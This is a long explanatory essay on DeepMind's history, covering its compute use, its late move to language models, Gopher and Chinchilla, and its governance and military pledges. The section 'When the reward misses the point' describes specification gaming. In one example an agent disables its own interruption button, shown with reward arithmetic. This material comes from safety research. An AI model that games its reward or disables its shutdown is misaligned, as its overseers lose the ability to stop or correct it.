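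AlphaStar and AlphaFold used the same generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. AlphaStar's league had 12 agents, each training on 32 TPUs for 44 days, for a total of 16,896 TPU-days. One AlphaFold model trained on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days. At two cores per TPU, that is about 704 TPU-days, one twenty-fourth as much. The AlphaFold team trained at least six such models, which would reduce the gap to a factor of four if each took equally long. Neither figure includes failed experiments, which can easily use more computing than the final run.

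AlphaFold was thus a fairly small diversion from AGI. If the science-first strategy caused a long delay, most of it probably came from the games, the part of the strategy that DeepMind regarded as work on AGI.

### The largest training runs of their time

DeepMind trained some of the largest AI systems in the world, which is not what one might expect of a laboratory that wanted to go slowly. OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (May 2018) estimated that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. It put AlexNet at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero.

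The language systems of the time used far less computing power to train than AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI estimated that Google's large 2016 translation system used about a twentieth as much. The first transformer, in 2017, used roughly a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, similarly reports that AlphaGo Zero and a close relative, AlphaGo Master, were the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. The next model on that scale was Google's chatbot Meena, in 2020. AlphaStar may also have reached that scale. A forum post by alexlyzhov (2021), *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, includes an estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP for it. That assumes each TPU in the AlphaStar paper was a board of four chips. If the paper was counting single chips, the total falls to a quarter of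 that.

| System | Year | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent | 2013 | games | 2 × 10¹⁵ | OpenAI |
| Google's translation system | 2016 | language | 7 × 10²¹ | OpenAI |
| First transformer | 2017 | language | 8 × 10¹⁸ | OpenAI |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | 1.5 × 10²³ | OpenAI |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | board games | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | Epoch AI |
| RoBERTa Large (Facebook) | 2019 | language | 8.5 × 10²¹ | Epoch AI |
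| OpenAI Five | 2019 | the video game Dota 2 | 6.7 × 10²² | Epoch AI |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II | 2 × 10²³ | alexlyzhov |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | language | 3 × 10²³ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | language | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |

The figure of 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaZero is probably too low. It is roughly what the 64 chips that trained the network could do in about nine hours of training, but DeepMind used another 5,000 chips to generate practice games. AlphaZero's training run was still much smaller than that of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 100 times as long according to the AlphaZero paper. OpenAI cites the two programs together as the most visible example of training spread over many chips.

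Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, even date the beginning of large-scale AI to AlphaGo. They found that from late 2015, some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the computing that the existing trend would suggest. They are not sure that these models form a separate category. But AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were so far ahead that the record for training computing appears to double about once a year with them in the data, and considerably faster without them.

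This is strong evidence that DeepMind was not short of computing power by 2017, so a lack of money, which may explain why it first chose games, was no longer a constraint. It is weaker evidence about caution, because even a very careful laboratory might train a huge system that can only play Go.

DeepMind might have had something like GPT-3 well before OpenAI if it had spent AlphaGo Zero's computing on language, though it could not simply have switched the chips to that task. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times the training compute of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had finished almost three years earlier. But thousands of chips can each play Go with hardly any communication between them, while chips that train one large language model have to exchange results constantly. There was also no tested method for training such a model in 2017.

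DeepMind's researchers also seem to have drawn a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero. Silver told Agence France-Presse in 2017 that people assume machine learning is all about big data and massive computation, but that "algorithms matter much more". Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* repeated the remark and noted that the program used only four processors, while the earlier version used 48. Those figures count only the processors used to play a match, and training took far more.

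Silver had a point, since the new algorithm learned in days what had taken its predecessor months. But OpenAI's researchers saw the same program as the latest point on a steep trend that they thought could continue for several more years. This looks more like a technical disagreement about what produces progress than a wish to go slowly, since Silver gave no sign of wanting less progress.

### When the reward misses the point

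An agent trained by reward learns whatever earns the reward, so it may satisfy the letter of a goal but miss its intent, which is called specification gaming. Researchers had seen this in Atari games before DeepMind's agent existed. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier program that exploited design flaws in several of the games.

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple example of a faulty reward. A boat on a small track gets three points each time it moves in the right direction onto a square marked with an arrow. The researchers wanted it to sail laps, but it could earn just as many points by moving back and forth over one arrow. The idea came from CoastRunners, a racing game in which OpenAI's researchers had found the same kind of fault.

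The boat race was one of several test worlds covering eight safety problems. In each one, the agent saw a reward, while the researchers kept a hidden score for how well it did what they actually wanted. They trained two standard agents for a million steps. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this, because neither agent had any way to handle such problems.

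One of the worlds shows why an agent might resist being switched off. The short route to the goal crosses a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. The agent can avoid this by taking a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, gives a reward of 42 for the short route if nothing stops the agent and 38 for the detour. A stopped agent loses a point for each of the 100 steps, so the average reward for the short route is:

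0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

An agent that maximises reward will press the button every time, even if it has no fear of being switched off, because it cannot reach its goal once it has stopped.

The main reason to think that DeepMind's route to AGI could have been more dangerous is that a general agent trained from scratch by reward would have no particular reason to share human habits or values. Self-play also tends to produce strategies that surprise people, which is welcome in Go because the rules limit what a move can do. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it is trained by reward, so it is much more likely to interpret a goal such as winning a boat race the way people intend. If DeepMind had led the field alone, AGI might have come later but been harder to control.

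One answer is that DeepMind's researchers found safety problems in small simulated worlds years before agents could do any damage. "AI Safety Gridworlds" tested agents on grids of at most ten squares by ten. Legg and his co-authors wrote that they had chosen the problems with very powerful AI in mind. Laboratories could study them cheaply and repeat each experiment thousands of times. A company that started with chatbots might not have examined how its systems respond to off switches until they could use a computer.

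Starting with language doesn't remove the problem either, since developers now train language models by reward as well. In 2026, researchers were still running these models in DeepMind's test worlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models saw only a text version of the grid and a list of possible moves, with no explanation of the goal or the dangers. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* also translates the problems into office tasks such as moving a database or handling support tickets.

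AlphaStar weakens the contrast between the two routes. By 2019 DeepMind was starting from human examples because this gave better results, and it would probably have done the same for harder tasks outside games. Its general agent might then have ended up less alien than one would expect from AlphaZero, though the reason would have been performance.

The gridworlds show that people at DeepMind took the dangers of AGI seriously at a time when most AI researchers paid them little attention. They are weaker evidence about whether DeepMind would have slowed down. A laboratory gives up very little by publishing a set of safety tests, and "AI Safety Gridworlds" did not suggest that anyone should stop building stronger agents until agents could pass the tests.

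### Self-play and search in reasoning models

The methods DeepMind developed for games became important again once developers had good language models to combine them with. Reasoning models, which spread rapidly in 2025 and 2026, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems that, like Go, have a clear measure of success, such as mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

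In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model that improved its reasoning in this way without first being trained on worked solutions by people. Like AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, it learned from its own attempts. It had no opponent, however, so this was not self-play in the strict sense. It also started from a language model already trained on a vast amount of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random moves.

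Reasoning models have brought back search in a looser form. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search before each move, on a scale where a 200-point advantage means winning three games out of four. Reasoning models also do better with more time to explore, although most explore by writing and checking text rather than building a tree of moves. DeepSeek's researchers tried AlphaGo's kind of tree search and gave up on it, partly because a sentence can continue in so many more ways than a game. Tree search works better in formal mathematics, where DeepMind's AlphaProof used AlphaZero's method to search for proofs that a computer can verify.

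The work on games therefore advanced general AI, but much of the benefit came only after others had shown what large language models could do. If DeepMind alone had led the field, reinforcement learning and search would have been ready before there was a model with broad knowledge of the world to apply them to. How long such a model took to arrive would have depended on when DeepMind turned to language, and on whether it would have done so without OpenAI's example.

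## Why did DeepMind come late to large language models?

DeepMind trained its first very large language model, Gopher, in the last weeks of 2020, about half a year after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. OpenAI had been working towards GPT-3 since 2018. DeepMind could have started just as early, since it had the chips and its parent company had invented the transformer. Its leaders may have seen what larger language models could do and held back because they thought it dangerous, or they may have expected such models to lead nowhere.

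### What DeepMind's leaders believed

Hassabis thought from the beginning that a machine could not become intelligent just by reading. His business plan for DeepMind listed "that language is intelligence expressed" as one of the field's mistaken ideas, according to *The Infinity Machine*, UX Magazine's excerpt from Mallaby's book. He regarded words as symbols that mean something only to someone who has acted in the world. A program from the 1990s could store the sentence "A dog has legs" but could not connect the word "legs" to the legs in a picture. AI researchers call this the grounding problem. Hassabis used to ask himself how much someone would know from reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not how heavy a glass feels in the hand or that it smashes when dropped.

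Hassabis also thought that human life was too varied for any collection of text to cover. He would have guessed that describing everything people might do took about 10⁵⁰ bits of information. The internet's roughly 14 trillion words, a little over 10¹³, turned out to be enough for most purposes. He told Mallaby that grounding was "the first thing I misjudged". He now believes that language models learn a good deal about the physical world because people who live in it wrote the text and correct the models' answers.

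DeepMind's research in 2017 reflected these beliefs. In UX Magazine's interview *Inside The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby describes a simulated landscape called Gaia, full of irregular trees, bushes and blades of grass. Its designers reasoned that human intelligence had evolved in nature, so artificial intelligence might need something similar. They told reinforcement learning agents to pick apples or find a path through the woods. But an agent could try millions of times without picking an apple, so it never received a reward to learn from. The computers of the time could not overcome this problem.

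In June of the same year, Google's researchers published the transformer. Mallaby says the talks with Google over independence distracted Hassabis at the time. That might explain why he paid little attention to one paper for a few months, but not why he regarded OpenAI's first GPT in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019 as something of a dead end. His doubts were reasonable then. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's remark that GPT-2 could barely count to five. Hassabis later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* episode that the success of scaling had surprised almost everyone, including the people who first worked on the idea.

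Other senior people at DeepMind were also betting on reinforcement learning. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" that an agent trying to earn reward in a rich enough environment would develop all the abilities associated with intelligence, including language. By then GPT-3 had been public for about a year and DeepMind had trained Gopher. Its researchers probably would not have kept defending reinforcement learning at such length if DeepMind's talk of it had only been a cover for worries about language models.

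The undated essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, by a former DeepMind employee, puts more weight on how the laboratory chose its projects. DeepMind liked problems where success was clear, such as beating a Go champion or winning a protein contest. GPT-3 did not solve a problem of this kind, and no one knew in advance how long to train it before it became interesting. The GPT-3 team included relatively few people with elite academic careers in machine learning, whereas DeepMind prized papers in leading journals. The project was also expensive and risky, and in 2019 OpenAI had more to prove. Mallaby similarly reports, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force.

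### Gopher

Gopher was clearly more than a side project. It has 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) report training it on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, books, news articles and computer code. The training took 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's chips in November and December 2020, or about 157,000 chip-days. That is between two and nine times as much as AlphaStar's league used, depending on how DeepMind counted AlphaStar's chips.

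The researchers tested Gopher on 152 tasks, and it beat earlier language models on about 81% of those that allowed a comparison. Increasing the model's size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and much less with mathematics and logic. With suitable instructions, Gopher could also hold a conversation. It discussed cell biology fairly well, but it wrongly named Naomi Osaka as the 2021 women's US Open champion and then denied having any doubts about its answers. Emma Raducanu won that tournament, months after Gopher's training had ended.

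### Was Gopher a response to GPT-3?

Mallaby tells UX Magazine that Hassabis changed his mind in 2020 when he saw GPT-3, because its answers no longer looked like regurgitated text. The dates in the Gopher paper fit this account. The team gathered its data over several months of 2020, using a copy of Wikipedia from October and web pages collected in November. Training took 920 hours in November and December, so it must have started by about 23 November, within weeks of the team collecting the web pages that made up nearly half of the training data. The team also followed OpenAI's approach closely, training Gopher on the same number of tokens as GPT-3 and using GPT-2's design with two changes.

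DeepMind had done some work on language before that. In the April 2026 interview on Versolexis, Hassabis said that DeepMind and the other leading labs had been "playing around with" transformers and reinforcement learning for language. Jack Rae, who led the Gopher research, had earlier worked on neural networks with large external memories, according to a profile by AI Engineer. A team starting from nothing would have struggled to train a model of Gopher's size within six months. Most likely, DeepMind already had a small group working on language, and GPT-3 persuaded its leaders to give that group thousands of chips.

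Outsiders would not have guessed this from DeepMind's announcements. In November and December 2020, while Gopher was training, its blog presented AlphaFold's solution to the protein-folding problem and MuZero, a program that learns to play games without being told the rules.

DeepMind trained Gopher a year before announcing it on 8 December 2021, and does not seem to have explained the wait. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) presented the model together with a method that lets a language model look up text while it writes, and a study of 21 ethical risks, including malicious use, misinformation and environmental damage. Preparing that study may have taken some of the year, and so may running the 152 tests of Gopher. DeepMind also had little commercial reason to hurry. Asked about selling Gopher, its vice president of research, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said, "That's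 not the focus right now" (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*).

### Chinchilla

DeepMind's next large language model, Chinchilla, corrected a mistake that OpenAI and DeepMind had both made. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examined how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers had recommended using most of any increase in computing to enlarge the model. With ten times as much computing, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and trained it on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's team found that model size and training text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2.

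The team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. One of its three methods was to fit this formula to the results:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is never completely predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. The compute budget is fixed, so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, and the best model size balances the two terms. The ideal size grew roughly with the square root of the budget under all three methods.

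OpenAI's researchers had gone wrong partly because they estimated the results of short training runs from longer runs that were only partway through. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of a run, which improves it further. The unfinished runs had not yet had this improvement, which biased the team's advice towards larger models.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher, but gave it only 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, over seven points more than Gopher. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also took much less computing power to run.

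The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models cost less to run.

### How far behind was DeepMind?

A simple formula estimates how much computing each model took to train:

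training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³, operations (FLOP).

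| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

DeepMind's own figures for Gopher are somewhat higher, at 5.8 × 10²³ in the Chinchilla paper and 6.3 × 10²³ in the Gopher paper. The Gopher paper's figure includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.

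By the end of 2020, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model that used about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3. DeepMind was then about seven months behind OpenAI, or somewhat more, because OpenAI must have finished training GPT-3 before publishing its paper. The public saw a gap of 18 months because Gopher was already a year old when it was announced, as one reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3*.

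Chinchilla also shows that DeepMind soon understood some aspects of training better than OpenAI had in 2020. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*². With the computing used to train GPT-3, the best model would have had about 51 billion parameters and read a trillion tokens, so OpenAI had made GPT-3 more than three times too large. DeepMind was good at this kind of research once it had a score to improve, and the loss provided one, much as Go had.

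These comparisons make DeepMind look a little better than they should, because following is easier than going first. OpenAI had to pay for GPT-3 before anyone knew whether it would be worth the money, while DeepMind could read the results. Training compute also doesn't measure experience with users, and the former employee's essay attributes most of OpenAI's apparent advantage to how quickly it released products. Even so, DeepMind caught up in training compute within months of deciding to, after roughly two years of not trying.

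### Gato and the wider portfolio

DeepMind kept its older ideas after GPT-3. When it launched Gopher, it still had doubts about reaching general intelligence through ever larger language models. Oriol Vinyals, who had led AlphaStar, told Kahn that language and scale were one part of a "broader portfolio of approaches". The Gopher researchers thought they would probably focus on transformers only until more efficient designs arrived.

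With Gato, presented in May 2022, DeepMind used the language modellers' method to build what it had always wanted, an agent that acts in many environments. Gato was a single transformer that could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its designers turned words, images, button presses and arm movements into tokens, then trained it to predict what should come next in recordings from 604 tasks. Many of the recordings came from reinforcement learning agents. Gato had only about 1.2 billion parameters, partly so that it could react fast enough to control a robot.

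Some of this attitude seems to have lasted. Millicosm's *Book review*, written in August 2026, says Hassabis, as a scientist, had no interest in language models and kept his teams on a wide range of projects, including weather prediction and theorem proving. The reviewer calls these choices reasonable but thinks Hassabis stepped back from running DeepMind because they didn't succeed. This is one blogger's opinion, and Google built the Gemini models in the same period, but the range of projects fits what Vinyals said in 2021.

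### Restraint or a mistaken bet?

The argument that DeepMind was late because of restraint rests mainly on how it treated Gopher after training it. Gopher's model card, which sets out the model's intended uses, limited it to DeepMind's own researchers and ruled out public release. Rae and colleagues described safety as a central motive for their work, arguing that safe AI depends on good language models because people will need to explain subtle wishes to machines and machines will need to explain their behaviour. DeepMind published its long list of risks while other companies were rapidly turning such models into products. Long before ChatGPT, it also had a system that could hold a conversation, but it did not release that system or Sparrow, a more careful chatbot it built later.

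That argument covers 2021 and 2022, when DeepMind already had a large language model, but it does little to explain why DeepMind had not built one earlier. A laboratory can hold back from building something dangerous only if its leaders think it will work. Until 2020 Hassabis thought language models would fail to reach general intelligence, and the objections he recalls are all about whether they could understand the world, not what people might do with them.

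DeepMind's quick change of course in 2020 could mean that GPT-3 had proved Hassabis wrong, or that the laboratory had held back out of caution and saw little point in waiting once a competitor had gone ahead. Its leaders' earlier beliefs are better evidence. The business plan dates from about 2010, when Hassabis had no failure to explain away, and "Reward is enough" defended a similar view more than a decade later. Evidence of restraint might be a 2018 memo advising DeepMind not to build larger language models because they might become too capable. In his long interviews with Hassabis, Mallaby instead found scepticism about such models.

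Hassabis's caution may have affected his choice of research indirectly, since someone who worries about AI may prefer to work in simulations he controls and be glad to have technical reasons for it. But the same person would also have had reason to like language models, which in 2019 could only write text, while DeepMind was training agents to pursue goals. Gopher's researchers argued that language would help with safety.

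DeepMind was also not especially slow to develop Gopher internally. Its researchers started training within weeks of finishing data collection, and they recorded that nobody had done an ethical review of that collection. Over the following year they worked out how to train a much better model with the same amount of computing power. If they were being cautious, it was about who could use the model, and perhaps about when to announce it, rather than about the pace of research.

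The delay before GPT-3 was therefore more likely due to a mistaken bet than to restraint, by odds of perhaps ten to one. Restraint is a much more plausible explanation for the year that Gopher stayed unpublished, though DeepMind's lack of interest in products and the time it took to test the model would explain a good part of that wait.

### What would have happened without OpenAI?

If DeepMind had chosen the wrong approach, without GPT-3 as evidence of the mistake, Hassabis might have kept treating language as a minor project. Eventually a large language model would have become cheap enough for a doubter to try. Suppose DeepMind would have spent only a tenth of what GPT-3 cost on an idea it doubted. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it would fall to a tenth of its 2020 level in a little over eight years, so DeepMind would have run the experiment in about 2028.

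The delay seems more likely to have been two to five years than eight, although this is only a guess. Researchers can see language models improve with size well before they train one as large as GPT-3, and Rae and colleagues note that another group had found similar steady improvement independently of OpenAI. Google's other AI group was also training chatbots by 2020 and could have urged DeepMind to train larger models. Some of DeepMind's own researchers would presumably have done the same. In the actual world they could leave for other labs, and Rae himself contributed to OpenAI's report on GPT-4 before leading work on reasoning for Google's Gemini models.

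DeepMind's restraint in releasing models would have mattered only after it had discovered for itself how well language models worked. It kept Gopher unpublished for a year while OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, so without a competitor it might have kept such a model private for longer. The public could then have waited several more years for a chatbot. But AGI would not have been delayed as long, because DeepMind's researchers would have kept improving their models in private, as they did between Gopher and Chinchilla.

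## What did the conditions of the 2014 sale to Google achieve?

DeepMind could keep a model like Gopher private only as long as Google agreed, because Google had owned the laboratory since January 2014. The founders had tried to prepare for disagreements with their new owner by attaching conditions to the sale. Two are publicly known: Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and it would set up an ethics board. Neither company has published the contract, so these terms are known from Hassabis, his colleagues and people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

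Hassabis may have had more choice about selling than DeepMind's early trouble with investors suggests. In *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843, Hodson reported that DeepMind had plenty of cash in 2014 and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Google could offer far more money and computing power than games were likely to bring in. But if Hassabis could walk away, he could ask for something in return, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating.

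### Who would control AGI?

Hodson also revealed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up and Google and DeepMind signed in the year before the sale. It was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind built AGI, control of the core technology would pass to an Ethics Board.

This account rests on very few sources. One unnamed person familiar with the sale described the agreement and said it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another, close to both companies, said all three founders sat on the board. Hassabis refused to be interviewed. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. Other outlets, such as 9to5Google, repeated the story from Hodson's article, so they do not corroborate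 it.

If the description is accurate, the agreement still had a large gap, because it applied to AGI and someone would have had to decide when a system counted as AGI. AlphaGo and Gopher clearly did not. If a chatbot improved a little every few months, there might never be an obvious moment for Google to hand it over, and by the time the board claimed it, Google might already have built it into its search engine and phones. How much this mattered would have depended on who could declare that AGI had arrived, how many members the board had and who appointed them, none of which is public.

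### The ethics board

According to *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (Hurn, 2017), neither company mentioned the ethics board when they announced the sale, and the public learned of it through a leak to the technology news site The Information. A few days later, *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) asked what DeepMind was so worried about, and whether the founders saw the board as a basic precaution or as a last hope of saving humanity from extinction.

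The board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The New York Times described the meeting in "Ego, Fear and Money" (2023). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, attended with its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Other guests included the investor Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. DeepMind's founders told the group they were pressing ahead with their research, though they knew it carried serious risks.

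Suleyman then gave a talk predicting that AI would spread disinformation and take so many jobs that an angry public would blame Google. He thought Google ought to share its wealth with the public through a basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk calls this the board's first and only meeting. Musk's chief of staff at the time, Sam Teller, told Isaacson that Musk came away convinced that Google's leaders would accept no limit on their power. The board also had a conflict of interest, since Musk and Hoffman were both funding OpenAI by December.

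DeepMind and Google went on talking about an ethics board for years without naming its members. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. Hassabis said their names would probably come out "shortly", and that he was trying to set up a similar external board for several computing companies to share. He also said DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethical advice when planning experiments.

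In December 2016 the names of the board's members were still secret. Suleyman said the board would concentrate on fully general learning systems and that the risks it was meant for were decades away, according to Nature World News (2016). Asked what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, he said he had put the same question to Page. In January 2017 DeepMind still would not say what the board discussed or whether it had officially met.

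Suleyman's "decades" are hard to reconcile with the forecasts of his co-founder Legg, who thought AGI would more likely than not arrive by 2028. A board that needed to be ready by then had about twelve years to recruit members, learn the technology and settle its powers, which would have been enough time only if someone had started.

The descriptions of the board don't match either. The guests at SpaceX came largely from outside DeepMind, the 2016 board was internal, and Hodson's source put the three founders on it. DeepMind may have replaced one board with another, or several bodies may have had the same name. By 2025 DeepMind had an AGI Safety Council led by Legg, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The council is internal, so its members judge their own employer's research.

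### Two other panels at Google

DeepMind tried a more open kind of oversight in medicine. In February 2016 it set up DeepMind Health under Suleyman, whose team was building Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient's condition got worse. The work required confidential hospital records, so Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. The panel's members were publicly known, unlike those of the ethics board.

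Hodson describes a dispute over how much power the panel had. One member, Mike Bracken, asked Suleyman to give the panel the powers of non-executive directors, the outside board members who can hold a company's managers to account. Several people familiar with the matter said Suleyman scoffed at this, and that Bracken left in December 2017 because he thought the panel was largely for show. DeepMind did not recall the incident. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, thought it was more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality to DeepMind and could say what they liked.

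The panel could therefore embarrass DeepMind but not overrule it, and it had no power over Google. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later it announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health. DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever connect patient data with Google's products or services. DeepMind replied that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that the transfer would not let Google use the data for other products.

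Google's own outside advisory council was much shorter-lived. Google announced the eight-member council in the spring of 2019, planned four meetings for that year, and cancelled it after little more than a week (Piper 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). The council was meant partly to consider questions such as whether Google could morally help the military improve its drones (ITPro, *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*).

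Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her remarks about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. Others objected to another member, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary.

Conflicts of interest are a problem for outside oversight, because people who know enough to judge an AI laboratory have often invested in a competitor or hope to sell the laboratory something. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind before he sat on its board. Google could reasonably have asked why it should show its most valuable research to such people. The board's secrecy made this worse, because no outsider could check the members for conflicts. A philosopher such as Ord had no competing company, but he could not make Google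 listen to him.

### From a ban to a balance of benefits and risks

The military condition is known from Hassabis, who told Wired in 2015, according to The Verge, that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Google had a possible military use for DeepMind's technology when it bought the company. Lin and Selinger pointed out that Google had acquired seven robotics companies the previous December alone, and that one of them, Boston Dynamics, held contracts with the American military.

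The condition covered DeepMind's technology but not the rest of Google's, which is presumably why it did not prevent Google from joining Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's employees protested in 2018, and the company withdrew. It then published a set of AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons made mainly to injure people and surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms.

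DeepMind separately signed a public pledge the same year on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. The company's three founders also signed, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

| Commitment | Who made it | What it ruled out | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale condition, 2014 | Google | any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Google now sells DeepMind's AI to armed forces |
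| AI Principles, 2018 | Google | AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people, and for surveillance that breaks international norms | Google removed these limits in February 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | DeepMind, its founders, Dean and thousands of others | taking part in or supporting the making or use of lethal autonomous weapons | the signers have not openly withdrawn it |

The 2018 principles had some effect while they lasted. According to Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, they led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. The principles were also public, so employees and reporters could compare Google's conduct with their exact wording. Nobody outside could do this with the terms of the sale.

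Google rewrote its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, used screenshots of the old page to show that Google had removed the section on applications to avoid. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights. In a joint blog post announcing the change, Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. Some readers suspected a more immediate motive because Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted.

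By then the sale condition had already lapsed in practice. Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American military and, as TIME had reported in 2024, to Israel's armed forces. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to have a chance of building AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said. He said the fundamental principle had always been to go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

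He said the policy had changed partly because the world had become more dangerous and he no longer took it for granted that democratic values would win. His other reason was that capable AI had become widely available, including models that anyone could download. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he added that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them. He wanted Google to focus on work it was unusually good at, such as defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

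These are serious reasons for changing a policy, but they are an odd defence of the statement that nothing had changed. Unlike a promise to weigh benefits and risks, a ban settles the matter before anyone offers a contract. Hassabis may have meant that the ban was always just one application of a deeper rule, which now leads to a different decision. That is consistent, but it also means that the founders' condition protected nobody if the people applying the rule later saw the world differently.

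### The Pentagon agreement

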